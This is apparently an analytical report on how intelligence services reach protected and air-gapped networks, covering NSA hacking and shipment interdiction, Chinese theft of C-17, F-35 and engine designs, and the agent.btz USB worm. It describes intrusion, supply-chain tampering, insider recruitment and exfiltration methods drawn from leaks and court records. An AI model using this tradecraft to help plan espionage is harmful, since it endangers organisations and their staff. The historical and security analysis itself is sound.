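Researchers can study the NSA's hacking through the agency's own briefings, budgets and staff articles, most of which Snowden gave to journalists in 2013. These documents give the fullest public view from inside a leading service's hacking operations. Mandiant, by contrast, had to infer how APT1 worked from the traces its operators left on victims' computers. The NSA documents also cover work that a victim's security company would rarely see, such as sending people to a target's building or intercepting a parcel on its way there.

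### Tailored Access Operations

Tailored Access Operations (TAO) was the NSA's hacking unit. According to Der Spiegel's *Inside TAO-Tailored Access Operations* (2013), the agency created it in 1997, and the unit described its job as "getting the ungettable".

The best guide to the structure of the NSA's hacking unit is The Intercept's *Tailored Access Operations 2007* (2019), a copy of a 20-slide internal briefing. The slides may be later than the title suggests, because 2007 is the date of the classification manual they cite. The title slide has a declassification date of April 2036, and NSA staff normally set that date 25 years ahead, so the final version could be from 2011.

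One TAO office chose and studied targets. The Remote Operations Center broke into them over networks and collected the data. Other offices wrote software implants for computers, built tools for telephone switches and maintained the servers that the operators worked through. An office for access technology and operations did the physical work. It also developed hardware implants and altered firmware, the built-in software that runs a device. According to the briefing, these implants were meant to reach "isolated or complex networks".

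Within that office, a Field Operations Division built equipment to extract data from isolated networks. It planned operations with the FBI and other agencies that run human sources. An expeditionary branch travelled worldwide for what the NSA called "Human-Enabled Close Access Cyber Operations". A third group studied how difficult targets communicated and looked for weaknesses that someone on site could exploit. The Persistence Division wrote implants that operators could install over a network or by intercepting the equipment.

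When TAO's field staff went to a site, or had a partner go, it was usually so that the Remote Operations Center could later collect data from it without anyone nearby.

Most break-ins needed no travel. TAO's operators used to send emails with links to infected websites, much as APT1 did, but these worked less than 1 percent of the time, according to an internal presentation quoted by Der Spiegel. Some uses of a newer set of tools, QUANTUM, worked up to 80 percent of the time, according to the same presentation. The NSA watched internet cables and routers for a target's traffic. When the target tried to open a website, an NSA server tried to answer before the real one. If it did, it sent the target's browser to another server, which infected the computer. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, used this method on engineers at the Belgian telecoms company Belgacom who were trying to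 open LinkedIn.

The presentation promoted QUANTUM, so its figures may be too high. Even if QUANTUM succeeds 80 percent of the time, it works only on computers that send requests over the internet.

### TAREX and the other agencies

The NSA relied heavily on agencies with people already abroad to do its on-site work. It worked with them partly through a programme named Target Exploitation, or TAREX. The NSA (2012) described TAREX in a guide for employees on which facts about it were secret.

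The NSA set up and funded TAREX and decided what it should collect. The US Army's Intelligence and Security Command managed it, and TAREX staff worked with human sources under the Army's legal authority, so a 2004 NSA briefing sheet was only partly right to call them the agency's "own" human intelligence staff. The agencies evidently took these boundaries seriously. In February 2012 an editor changed "covert" to "clandestine" in the guide's description of TAREX's work with human sources, because only the CIA could conduct covert operations.

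TAREX staff were based in Germany, South Korea and Beijing. They also took part in CIA, FBI and Defense Intelligence Agency operations, and some worked under cover at American embassies. The Intercept points out that Germany, South Korea and China all have large makers of telecommunications equipment, which would make them useful places to tamper with shipments. But the guide does not describe what the staff there did, and TAREX also did other work. Anthony Shaffer, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer, said its people in Afghanistan worked in teams of two or three and gathered intelligence at close quarters.

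The 2004 briefing sheet also refers to NSA personnel under cover in connection with "specific commercial entities". The Intercept could not establish whether the companies were American or foreign, or whether the personnel held jobs there or only visited under false pretences. Undercover personnel with jobs at a company could collect secrets as insiders, without the NSA having to recruit an existing employee.

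A separate NSA and CIA programme, the Special Collection Service, worked from about 80 American diplomatic sites. According to The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, a 2011 presentation described these sites as a "home field advantage" in the adversary's territory and mentioned opportunities for supply-chain work. The sites gave the NSA a small part of the advantage that Soviet intelligence had when it bugged the American embassy's typewriters on Soviet soil.

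The NSA's *Computer Network Exploitation (CNE) Classification Guide* (2010) used "remote subversion" for remote intrusion and "physical subversion" for anything done with access to the device or its building. It listed four kinds of physical subversion: close-access, off-net, supply-chain and hardware-implant work. In off-net operations, people worked secretly in the field to support a computer break-in. Supply-chain operations were interdictions, or intercepted shipments.

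These categories overlap, so the list does not describe four separate programmes. A team that puts a chip into an intercepted router is doing off-net, supply-chain and hardware-implant work at the same time, and in the guide "close access" is little more than another name for physical subversion.

The NSA guarded its physical work more closely than its remote work. Details of a tool for remote subversion were classified at least Secret, while the same details of a tool for physical subversion were Top Secret. One likely reason is that exposing a physical operation can endanger the people who carried it out.

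### Intercepting a shipment

The clearest account of an interdiction is the NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article for staff by the head of TAO's access and target development group. It describes an operation against the state-run Syrian Telecommunications Establishment.

The NSA first learned that the company had ordered network devices for its internet backbone, the main lines that carry a country's traffic. The NSA's partner agencies then helped divert the shipment to a secret location, though the article does not explain how. TAO's access staff carefully opened the boxes and installed beacons with support from the Remote Operations Center. They then repacked the equipment and sent it on to the company.

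Several months later, one of the beacons connected to the NSA's servers. The operators used the connection to take further control of the device and explore the network around it. They found that the country's mobile phone traffic ran over the same backbone, which the NSA had not known. The agency had never broken into that mobile network before, but it could now automatically copy records of who called whom and where they were. It went on to reach other mobile networks in the region.

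The author called such operations some of the most productive in TAO. That may be true, but the author ran part of the work and was telling colleagues about a success. The article gives no figure for how many shipments the NSA intercepted or how many beacons never made contact. The Syrian operation also depended on some luck, since nobody had planned its most valuable result.

It was not an attack on an air-gapped system, either, because the beacon could reach the NSA over the customer's own network.

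A later case involved a more isolated target, a segregated network for classified phone calls. The Intercept's *NSA Supply Chain Attack From PMR 4-24-13* (2019) reproduces a slide from an internal NSA review in April 2013 that categorizes the network as traditionally inaccessible. The owner's name is blacked out.

NSA analysts found detailed plans for the network and traced an equipment order to a supplier in China. They searched intercepted communications for email addresses and other identifiers of people connected with the purchase, and TAO hacked the computers of important support staff. The analysts drafted urgent cables to American stations overseas and foreign partners, and changed their working hours to collaborate with the stations almost in real time. The team on the ground learned from documents on the hacked computers how to copy the original packing, so that the customer would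 not notice that anyone had opened the boxes.

Hacking thus helped prepare the interdiction. The network's owners had separated their phones from other systems, but the people who bought and supported the equipment still used computers that TAO could reach. The analysts also learned in detail how the target bought its hardware, which they expected to give them more opportunities.

The slide records only that the team intercepted the shipment, though The Intercept describes the operation as successful. Because the slide doesn't record whether an implant ever sent anything back, it shows that the NSA could tamper with equipment for a segregated network, but not whether the agency could get secrets out of one this way.

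### The ANT catalogue

TAO's staff could choose ready-made tools from a 2008 catalogue produced by an NSA division known as ANT. Der Spiegel published the catalogue in December 2013. Gizmodo's *A Peek Inside the NSA’s Spy Gear Catalog* mentions phone software that reports a person's location or switches on the microphone. Many of the software implants attack the BIOS, the first code that runs when a computer starts. An implant there can survive even if the owner wipes the hard drive and reinstalls everything.

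Other tools were physical objects. Time's *The TAO of the NSA* lists special monitor cables, USB sticks with radio transmitters and fake base stations for intercepting mobile phone signals. One radio device, Cottonmouth I, fitted inside an ordinary-looking USB plug that someone had to connect to the target's computer. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA can spy on computers via radio, Snowden leaks show*, such plugs could send stolen data to a hidden relay station up to eight miles (13 kilometres) away.

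The catalogue is good evidence of what the NSA could supply, but it doesn't show how often anyone used each item. Its origin is also less certain than that of the other documents. WILL's *Report Details NSA’s Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data* notes that Der Spiegel did not explain how it had obtained the material. The radio technique has some independent support. David Sanger of the New York Times told PBS that his newspaper had earlier withheld a few details about it at the government's request.

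### What the numbers count

The most quoted figure for American hacking is 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, which The Hindu reported from intelligence budget documents obtained by the Washington Post. An NSA guide distinguishes network exploitation, which gathers information, from network attack, which disrupts or destroys it. The reported total does not show how many operations were of each kind. Readers may assume that all 231 were sabotage because The Hindu discussed them alongside Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme.

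Der Spiegel reported that TAO alone carried out 279 operations in 2010. The documents behind the two figures probably define an operation differently. Otherwise, American activity fell by at least a sixth in a year, even though TAO was among the fastest-growing parts of the NSA. Der Spiegel also reports that TAO gained access to 258 targets in 89 countries in the mid-2000s. A target could be one person's computer or a whole telephone company.

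The counts of implants are much larger. GENIE was the NSA project that paid for TAO's break-ins. Its chapter in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's secret budget request for 2013, *GENIE*, set a target of 85,000 to 96,000 "points of presence" worldwide. News reports generally treated these as infected computers, though they could include routers, firewalls and other devices. *N.S.A. Devises Radio Pathway into Computers* (Sanger and Shanker, 2014) put the number of computers with NSA software at nearly 100,000.

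The NSA planned to actively use only a small share of these footholds. The budget set targets of 9,000 to 10,000 active accesses and 750 to 800 accesses cited in intelligence reports. For every hundred devices the NSA planned to have a presence on, it planned to use about ten and cite fewer than one. These are targets, not results, but they suggest that the NSA kept many implants in reserve in case they became useful.

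GENIE's budget request was $651.7 million, with 1,231 civilian and 639 military positions. The request covered software, infrastructure, staff and field operations together, so it does not show how much the NSA spent on physical access. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Black Budget*, the whole intelligence budget was $52.6 billion, of which $4.3 billion went to cyber operations, including defence.

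*SIGINT Enabling* (2013) describes a budget request separate from interdiction. The NSA asked for $254.9 million to influence the designs of commercial products, openly or secretly, so that it could exploit them later. Unlike interdiction, which alters one customer's shipment, weakening a design affects everyone who buys the product.

In its GENIE budget, the NSA asked for an extra $25.1 million to buy software vulnerabilities secretly and make its tools harder to remove. It also asked for 67 more military positions, 61 of them to develop and manage physical access at home and abroad, while total civilian positions fell slightly. The agency was therefore adding people for physical work even as it automated more of its remote hacking, although the same budget cut $1.8 million from other off-net activities.

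### When the NSA used physical access

According to the GENIE budget, TAO's operators usually broke into a system remotely with existing tools, because this was quicker, cheaper and less risky. When they could not get remote access, field teams placed a hardware implant or altered software in or near the target, usually with help from another agency. They collected signals at short range only if "absolutely necessary". The budget doesn't say why this came last, but a receiver or a person has to stay close to the target for as long as the collection continues.

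The implant figures fit this order. Der Spiegel reports that the NSA installed most of its implants over networks, as do Sanger and Shanker. The Intercept concludes that supply-chain attacks seem rare compared with ordinary hacking. All three accounts draw heavily on leaked NSA documents, so they are not independent. But the officials who wrote the budget had little reason to misstate such a routine preference in a secret document.

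The Office of the Director of National Intelligence recorded the end of a one-year, $3.4 million effort to deliver implanted equipment to al-Qaeda. Dividing GENIE's budget by its target number of active accesses gives roughly $70,000 per access, so the al-Qaeda effort cost as much as almost 50 average accesses. The comparison is crude because one shipment may contain many devices, and a single access to al-Qaeda could be worth far more than most others.

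The NSA used physical access against internet-connected networks as well as air-gapped ones. The Syrian backbone was connected to the internet by definition, and the briefing's phrase "isolated or complex networks" covers systems that were online but hard to penetrate. The NSA used field operations against networks that were hard to hack remotely because they were well defended, used unfamiliar equipment or had no outside connection. The documents don't give the proportion of each.

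TAO was already organised to handle cases where remote access failed, which matters to anyone who relies on an air gap. Each isolated network took more effort, and TAO had to wait for an opportunity, such as an equipment order or a person with access to the building. A service with these resources probably could not have handled 85,000 devices this way, but it would not need to if it wanted the contents of one building.

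### How far the documents can take us

This conclusion rests on a partial record. Journalists published a selection of the documents, often with names and results removed. The Intercept says they give a "fragmented and incomplete" picture of supply-chain operations. Classification guides show what kinds of work an agency did, but not how often. Staff articles are more likely to describe successes than failures.

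The documents are also old. The latest are from 2013, and the NSA has since changed TAO's name to Computer Network Operations. American Megatrends, which makes BIOS software, told The Intercept that its industry had greatly improved security since 2012. Some of the tools in the ANT catalogue would presumably fail against a modern server. The preference for remote access may have lasted longer than the tools because it is based on cost and risk.

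Most of the known targets held communications, not engineering secrets. A beacon in a telephone network can supply new call records every day, but a thief who wants an engine design or an AI model may need to take a large set of files only once. The NSA's methods would give the thief access to a machine, but the Syrian case is of little help in understanding how to remove the files unnoticed.

Few other countries have as many embassies, partner services and intercepted cables as the United States, but tampering with equipment does not always take such resources. According to an American intelligence wiki quoted by The Intercept, France's foreign intelligence service began supplying computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services in 2002, and by 2004 it could read everything they processed. The wiki attributes this to a source with only indirect access. If the account is correct,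 France did not have to intercept a shipment because it supplied the equipment itself.

American analysts expected their adversaries to choose between routes in a similar way. A 2009 National Intelligence Estimate, the joint view of the American intelligence agencies, judged that China was using insiders, close access and remote access, and probably supply-chain operations. It predicted that foreign services would use insiders and tampering to get around the extra security on classified American networks, although these methods took more resources. The analysts said they were very uncertain about the scale of supply-chain operations. Victims were reluctant to report them and the agencies lacked the technology to detect them reliably, so the small number of known cases was weak evidence that they were rare.

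## 2006 to 2022: Chinese theft of aircraft and engine designs

Court cases about stolen aircraft technology involve insiders, close access and remote intrusion, which supports the American estimate of 2009. China's armed forces wanted transport aircraft and stealth fighters, and its planners wanted an airliner that could compete with Boeing and Airbus. According to Roll Call's *Underground hackers and spies helped China steal jet secrets* (2019), Chinese economic planning agencies forecast in the mid-2000s that the country would be the world's largest aviation market by 2022.

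Most of the evidence comes from American prosecutors and the FBI. One defendant admitted some of their claims and juries accepted some, but the rest remain accusations.

### Papers on the F-35 and the F-22

In April 2006 Chinese hackers broke into NASA networks that Lockheed Martin and Boeing managed, and took information about the Space Shuttle Discovery, according to a list of espionage cases by CSIS, an American think tank. Lockheed also makes the F-35 and F-22 stealth fighters. *Cyber enabled espionage in the aviation sector* (2019), a memo from CERT-EU, the European Union's computer security team, mentions reports that Chinese hackers broke into Lockheed itself in May 2011. Neither source connects these break-ins with F-35 data.

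The evidence is much firmer for one F-35 document, the flight test plan. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, translated it and emailed the translation to a hacker in China on 3 May 2012. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) describes the plan, which set out how many aircraft Lockheed would test, for how many hours and with which instruments, and how pilots and engineers would find the F-35's limits. Skilled staff had spent nearly 60,000 hours on the plan, about a year's work for 30 people.

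The same hacker had earlier sent Su photographs of a computer screen showing a training presentation on the F-22's missile launcher. The launcher ejects missiles from inside the aircraft, because carrying them on the outside would make the F-22 less stealthy. One witness said that the diagrams and measurements in the presentation would let a competitor reverse-engineer much of the work behind the launcher. According to The Register (2014), investigators believed the group had taken 220 megabytes of material on the F-22 in total.

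Defense News' *Chinese Businessman Pleads Guilty of Spying on F-35 and F-22* (2016) quotes an email in which Su wrote that the F-35 material would let China "stand easily on the giant's shoulders". He hoped to sell the material, so he had reason to exaggerate. A rival can learn from a test plan how Lockheed's engineers approached a hard problem, but can't build a fighter from it.

Investigators could not always work out which company had lost a particular file, because main contractors shared the work on these aircraft with other firms and passed documents to them under confidentiality agreements. Lockheed could therefore have lost documents through a partner's network even if its own was secure.

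### How a businessman directed the hackers

Su's company, Lode-Tech, had only a handful of employees and specialised in aircraft cable harnesses, according to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*. But Su had trained in aviation and knew people throughout the industry. From October 2008 until 2014, he worked with two hackers in China, whom prosecutors identified as military officers, and could tell them which networks were worth breaking into.

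The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin* sets out the facts Su admitted. On 14 December 2009 he sent one of the hackers an email headed "Target", with the names and positions of American executives attached. Three days later he sent email addresses for four people connected with a European company. On 21 January 2010 the hacker sent him an archive named after the C-17, a large Boeing military transport aircraft, and asked him which files were important. Four days later Su returned a list with the useful files marked in yellow.

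One such list of files was 1,467 pages long. Su marked 146 files and folders on it for the hacker to steal, including 19 with "testing" in their names. He also translated stolen documents, showed some to experts in China, and helped write reports on what the group had taken and why it was valuable.

Mandiant could only infer that APT1 had help from industry experts, but Su's emails show that he played that role in a different operation. He helped the hackers avoid downloading files that nobody needed, which left less unusual traffic for Boeing to notice.

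The number of C-17 files the hackers took is uncertain. The FBI's complaint put it at 630,000 files totalling 65 gigabytes, according to Courthouse News, but prosecutors wrote in the sentencing papers that one of the hackers claimed 85,000. The larger figure may include files that the hackers could see but did not copy, since the Washington Free Beacon's *China Hacked F-22, F-35* describes the 630,000 as files to which they gained access. Even 65 gigabytes is only a hundredth of the largest theft that Mandiant saw APT1 commit.

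### A network that was usually disconnected

The hackers said they first got into Boeing in January 2010. They reported finding 18 domains (separately administered parts of the network) and about 10,000 machines behind firewalls and intrusion detection systems. According to Defense News, they claimed the C-17 data was on a "secret network" that was not open 24 hours a day and was "normally physically isolated". Staff on the C-17 project could connect it only after verifying a code.

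If this is accurate, the network was air-gapped for only part of the day, because the gap closed whenever a Boeing engineer connected it to do some work. The hackers were already inside Boeing's ordinary network, so they only had to wait for an engineer to connect the two.

The hackers' description of Boeing's network may not be accurate. They were telling a customer or a superior how much "painstaking labor" the theft had taken, and a difficult target made them look better. The FBI confirmed that a long list of C-17 files in the emails matched the files and folders on Boeing's systems in detail. The match shows that the hackers had seen the directory, but not that the network was as isolated as they claimed.

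The hackers took as much care over removing the files, sending them through servers in countries such as France, Japan, Singapore and the United States to avoid diplomatic and legal trouble for China. The files ended up on a computer in Hong Kong or Macao, where somebody collected them and carried them into mainland China by hand.

### Su's sentence and China's denial

Canadian authorities arrested Su in the summer of 2014, and he pleaded guilty in California in March 2016. Prosecutors asked for 57 months in prison and his lawyers for 30. The judge sentenced him to 46 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*.

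The two sides also argued about what the files were worth. An Air Force colonel who ran the C-17 programme calculated that seven of the stolen technical manuals would have cost about $1.9 million to produce. An expert for the defence, who had not read them, put the cost at about $742,000. Su expected "big money" for the C-17 data but complained in an email that a Chinese company was "too stingy" and had paid $5,000.

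The Chinese government denied any involvement, according to *Chinese man sentenced to almost four years in US prison*, but this is hard to reconcile with the reports that Su and the hackers addressed to the Second Department of the Chinese army's General Staff. Su's lawyers disputed that he had knowingly stolen trade secrets for a foreign government, but prosecutors used the file history of one of these reports to show that he had edited it. The emails still leave some doubt about who was in charge. Su wanted to make money, and he may have been offering the army stolen data on his own initiative rather than following its orders.

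### The campaign for the C919's engine

The C919 is an airliner built by the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC), a state-owned company. COMAC chose to power it with the LEAP-1C, an engine made by CFM International, a joint venture between the American company GE Aviation and the French company Safran. *China-linked cyberspies Turbine PANDA targeted aerospace firms for years* (Paganini, 2019) dates the first intrusions to January 2010, after COMAC chose the engine. The American security company CrowdStrike named the hackers Turbine Panda.

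China was a customer for the engine but also a potential competitor, because another state-owned company was trying to develop a comparable one. The fullest official summary of the campaign is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*, a press release about charges against ten people. The following account of the hacking is based on prosecutors' allegations, except for the events in Suzhou, which also came up at a later trial.

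The Jiangsu bureau of the MSS, in Nanjing, ran the campaign. According to Dark Reading's *Chinese Intel Agents Indicted for 5-Year IP Theft Campaign*, Zha Rong, a division director, oversaw it and recruited people inside the companies. A section chief, Chai Meng, dealt with Liu Chunliang, who coordinated the hackers and paid for their servers. The group broke into 13 companies.

By 8 January 2010 the hackers had broken into Capstone Turbine, a gas turbine maker in Los Angeles. They wanted its data, and they also used its website as a "watering hole", planting malware there to infect visitors from other firms. Kozy (2022), who had worked for the FBI and CrowdStrike, describes 2010 to 2012 in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* as a period of preparation for the C919 campaign. The Capstone attack fits that description, since a site that aviation engineers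 visit can give hackers access to many other companies.

From August 2012 to January 2014, the hackers repeatedly attacked a technology company in San Diego, again partly to use its website. They also broke into companies in Arizona, Massachusetts and Oregon that made parts for the engine. Besides infected websites, they used deceptive emails and took over domains by breaking into the firms that register them. The campaign lasted until at least May 2015, when the Oregon company found and removed the malware.

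These hackers were contractors, not soldiers like those in Unit 61398. Kozy says that the MSS probably had little hacking skill of its own in the early 2000s and hired outsiders. Some recruits preferred this work to the army because it paid better and let them avoid physical training and military dormitories. Using contractors also made it easier for the government to deny involvement.

But the MSS had less control over these hackers. One of them, Zhang Zhang-Gui, allegedly gave malware from the operation to a friend, who used it and other tools to attack the San Diego company for his own purposes for more than 18 months. These extra intrusions gave the company more chances to discover the hacking.

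Chinese groups other than Turbine Panda were interested in the same industry. In 2014, according to CERT-EU, a group that CrowdStrike considered separate infected the website of the French aerospace industry association, probably to reach Safran among others. Turbine Panda's thefts therefore don't account for everything China took from the engine's makers.

### The office in Suzhou

The French manufacturer had an office in Suzhou, in the Jiangsu bureau's province. CrowdStrike concluded that the bureau turned to employees only in the rare cases where its hackers could not get in alone. The NSA had the same preference, according to its budget documents.

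The bureau recruited two Chinese employees in the company's Suzhou office, Tian Xi and Gu Gen. Gu was the office's head of information technology and security. Tian received malware from an MSS officer and infected one of the company's computers with it on 25 January 2014. The Department of Justice's release about the charges does not describe how he did it, but according to CrowdStrike, the employees the bureau recruited usually planted malware with USB drives.

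Evidence from a later trial showed that the MSS targeted the office in China to get into the company's network in France. The infected computer belonged to a French employee who often travelled to Suzhou for work, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. It had legitimate access to the French network, so the hackers would not need to break through the network's defences from outside. An MSS officer had ordered the infection in 2013, so it may have taken some time to arrange.

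A month later, on 26 February 2014, foreign law enforcement told the company that it had malware on its systems. The company was relying on Gu to deal with the intrusion, but he warned the MSS, and on the same day Chai and Liu had the internet domain that connected the malware to them deleted.

The MSS had the advantage of working on its own territory, as the Soviet service did when it bugged the embassy typewriters. The French employee took his computer to China as an ordinary part of his job.

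### Xu Yanjun and the engineer from Cincinnati

Xu Yanjun, the officer who had given the order in the Suzhou case, also tried to recruit people who worked outside China. He had joined the MSS in 2003 and become a deputy division director in its Jiangsu bureau. *Criminal Complaint* (Hull, 2018) describes how he worked in unusual detail. Hull was the FBI investigator whose sworn statement supported Xu's arrest.

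Xu posed as Qu Hui, an official at a Jiangsu association for promoting science and technology. He worked closely with the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, one of China's leading engineering universities. The university would invite a foreign expert to give a talk, and Xu would help with the arrangements. In a 2013 message, he reminded a contact that the "customer", meaning the expert, did not know who they were.

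In March 2017 a deputy director at the university wrote to an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati, inviting him for an "exchange". The university later asked him to focus on the design and manufacture of engine parts made from composites, which make GE's fan blades lighter and more durable. He gave his talk on 2 June and had meals with Xu before and after it. The hosts covered his expenses and paid him $3,500.

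The engineer seems to have had second thoughts. He asked the university to delete its copies of his slides and sent a version with some content removed. After his trip, the FBI took over the correspondence with Xu, posing as the engineer.

In January 2018 Xu asked for information about "system specification, design process". He agreed that sending this directly from a company computer might be unwise. GE, which was cooperating with the FBI, approved a two-page document with a warning that its contents were proprietary. Xu then sent a list of questions about the design criteria for composite fan blades and the casing around them. When he heard that some of the answers were commercial secrets, he replied that they could discuss it in person.

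Xu also asked for a list of all the files on the engineer's work laptop, which Su Bin's hackers had obtained from their targets by breaking in, and explained how to create and sort it. GE sent Xu a version with everything sensitive removed. He called it "pretty good stuff" and asked whether the engineer could bring the laptop on a business trip to Europe and copy the files to a portable drive beforehand. Xu said there was no need to rush, because this would not be the last time if they were going to do business together.

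On 1 April 2018 Xu travelled to Belgium to meet the engineer, carrying cash and photographs of the engineer. Police there arrested Xu, and Belgium extradited him to the United States, where he became the first Chinese intelligence officer to stand trial after extradition. In November 2021 a jury convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

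The case is good evidence of the MSS's methods, but the theft failed. Once the FBI had taken over, Xu received only what GE had agreed to send. He had probably obtained more from other visitors. The trial evidence showed that he worked with colleagues who hacked or copied visitors' computers in their hotel rooms while the MSS took the visitors out to dinner. Hull also describes messages from April 2014 in which Xu said he was bringing material on landing gear, de-icing and flight controls. He planned to find people in China who could read it before an expert gave a seminar, which would have let them ask the expert about anything the documents left unclear.

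### Two other human cases

Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, helped Xu find people to recruit. The MSS formally registered him in January 2014. Xu gave him the names of at least nine people in the United States, and Ji sent back background reports on them. In May 2016 he joined the US Army through a programme for foreigners with valuable skills, and he planned to become a citizen and obtain a top-secret clearance. He later told an undercover FBI officer that his military identity card let him into every base, and he offered to photograph aircraft carriers for the MSS. A jury in Chicago convicted him in September 2022.

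Xiaoqing Zheng, an American engineer, worked for GE from 2008 to 2018. According to CERT-EU's summary of the accusations against him as of April 2019, he sought to benefit China by taking calculations for sealing and improving turbines. In 2014 GE learned that he had copied 19,020 files to a USB device, and in 2016 or 2017 it restricted the use of such devices. Zheng then encrypted files on his work computer with a program that GE did not use, so the company installed software to monitor him. He allegedly hid the data inside the code of ordinary digital photographs and emailed it to his private account.

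The USB restriction forced Zheng to use a method that left more traces. But GE had known about the 19,020 files for at least two years before it introduced the restriction. Nothing in the 2019 accusations shows that an intelligence service recruited Zheng, so he is better described as an insider than as a human source.

### Which steps an air gap would have blocked

The table compares how each operation would have gone if each company had kept its designs on a network with no outside connection, while its ordinary office network stayed online.

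| Case | Choosing the target | Access | Removal | What the air gap would have blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su Bin and the C-17 | A businessman named firms and people, then picked files from lists | Remote intrusion | Internet, then a courier into China | Access, removal and the choice of files |
| Engine suppliers, 2010–2015 | MSS officers directed hackers | Remote intrusion | Internet | Access and removal |
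| The Suzhou office | Two recruited employees | An employee infected a colleague's computer | Internet | Removal, and the malware's path from the office network to the designs |
| Xu and the GE engineer | University invitation, then a list of files | Attempted recruitment | Laptop or portable drive (planned) | Nothing, if the files were already on the laptop |
| Xu's other visitors | University invitations | Close access in hotel rooms | Copied on the spot | Nothing |
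| Zheng (alleged) | His own knowledge of the files | Insider | USB device, later email | Email |
| Ji | Background reports on possible recruits | None | None | Nothing |

An air gap would have made the most difference in the cases that involved the most data. If Boeing's C-17 folders had been air-gapped, the hackers could not have browsed them from China, and Su would have had no lists of them to mark in yellow. He could still have told the hackers which companies and executives to investigate.

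Isolating the network would have done little to protect material that engineers carried with them. Xu wanted whatever was on the GE engineer's laptop, and a laptop taken on a business trip is outside that network. GE could have banned design files from laptops, but its engineers presumably needed some of them when they visited factories and customers. If the hackers' description is correct, Boeing's staff kept reconnecting their secret network because of the same need.

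How far the Suzhou malware could spread depended on how strictly the company kept its networks apart. It could have moved from the French employee's computer to the office network in France and gone no further, unless somebody carried an infected file or USB stick across to the design network.

### What China gained

The court papers are much better evidence of what the thieves took than of what Chinese manufacturers did with it. Defense News reported suspicions about Xian Aircraft Industrial Corporation, which was building the Y-20, a transport aircraft that looks like the C-17. The likeness is weak evidence of copying, because aircraft designed to carry heavy loads to short runways tend to look similar. Su's emails show that somebody paid for C-17 data, but the price of $5,000 suggests that the buyer did not expect it to transform a major aircraft programme.

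The results for engines are somewhat clearer. Chinese engineers developed the CJ-1000AX as a domestic engine for the C919, and industry reports noted several similarities to the LEAP. Again, two engines for the same airliner have to meet many of the same requirements. Kelly, reporting on CrowdStrike's findings, wrote that the hackers might have saved China billions of dollars in development costs. But CrowdStrike also thought China's civil aviation industry was still far from independent. The C919 first flew in May 2017 and still had Western engines when it entered airline service in 2023.

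China had ways to learn from foreign manufacturers besides espionage. According to Roll Call, CrowdStrike listed joint ventures and forced technology transfer alongside hacking and theft by insiders. It is difficult to know whether a Chinese supplier that improved had learned from a stolen file, a foreign partner or its own mistakes.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that theft has not achieved more because modern weapons have become too complex to copy from plans alone. Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, held by experienced engineers and by organisations that have spent years making the parts work together. An imitator has to build up similar experience before it can use what it has stolen.

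GE's fan supports the argument that stolen drawings are not enough to copy such technology. According to Hull, the company had spent decades on costly trial and error with the composite materials. When Xu was sentenced, several years after the hacking campaign had ended, the Department of Justice said that no other company in the world had been able to duplicate the fan module. Prosecutors had reason to stress how special it was, and nobody has shown that China had stolen the full design. But Xu asked about the criteria behind the drawings, which he would have had less reason to do if the drawings had been enough.

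His questions also point to a weakness in the argument. Tacit knowledge is hard to steal from a server, but an intelligence service can invite the people who have it to give a talk, and ask them questions. The university in Nanjing provided an audience of specialists who could understand the answers. They would not have gained decades of experience from an hour with an engineer, but they might have learned which of their own experiments were not worth doing.

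Some documents also record a surprising amount of know-how. The F-35 test plan contained the judgements of Lockheed's engineers about what to test, in which order and at what cost. A Lockheed witness said these choices were valuable partly because they came from the engineers' expertise. Hull similarly wrote that a competitor with the secrets of GE's fan could "short-circuit" its own research and spend far less.

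Much of the disagreement is about how to measure success. China had not built a LEAP engine without Western help by the time the C919 entered service, but the campaign may well have saved its engineers some years of work, as Fuchs's reports did for Soviet physicists. Glitz and Meyersson found that stolen information helped East Germany most where it was already close to the leaders. If the same is true of China, the files it took between 2010 and 2015 may be more useful to its engineers now than they were at the time.

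## 2008 to 2026: how services have reached networks with no outside connection

The hackers who targeted Boeing's C-17 files claimed to have reached a network that was offline most of the time. Some military and industrial networks are supposed to stay disconnected permanently, and malware has reached several of those too. Far more is publicly known about how the malware got in than about whether any secrets came out.

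### USB sticks on the Pentagon's classified networks

In October 2008, NSA analysts noticed a program on a classified US military network trying to contact a computer outside it. The program, agent.btz, had reached the network that the Defense and State departments use for secret material and another that carries top-secret intelligence. Nakashima (2011) reconstructed the case in the Washington Post article *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* from interviews with two dozen current and former officials.

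Agent.btz was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Any USB stick plugged into an infected computer picked up a copy and could infect the next computer. Soldiers routinely used sticks to download combat imagery and share reports. Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, later said the Pentagon had not thought anyone could penetrate its classified networks.

Accounts of the first infection differ. Lynn (2010), in *Defending a New Domain*, wrote that a foreign intelligence agency put the code on a USB stick that ended up in a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Officials who spoke to Nakashima thought someone in Afghanistan had probably used a stick in an internet café and then in a classified machine. The worm had been circulating on the internet for months by then, so the second account does not require a spy near the base. Investigators collected thousands of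 sticks but never identified the one that caused the first infection.

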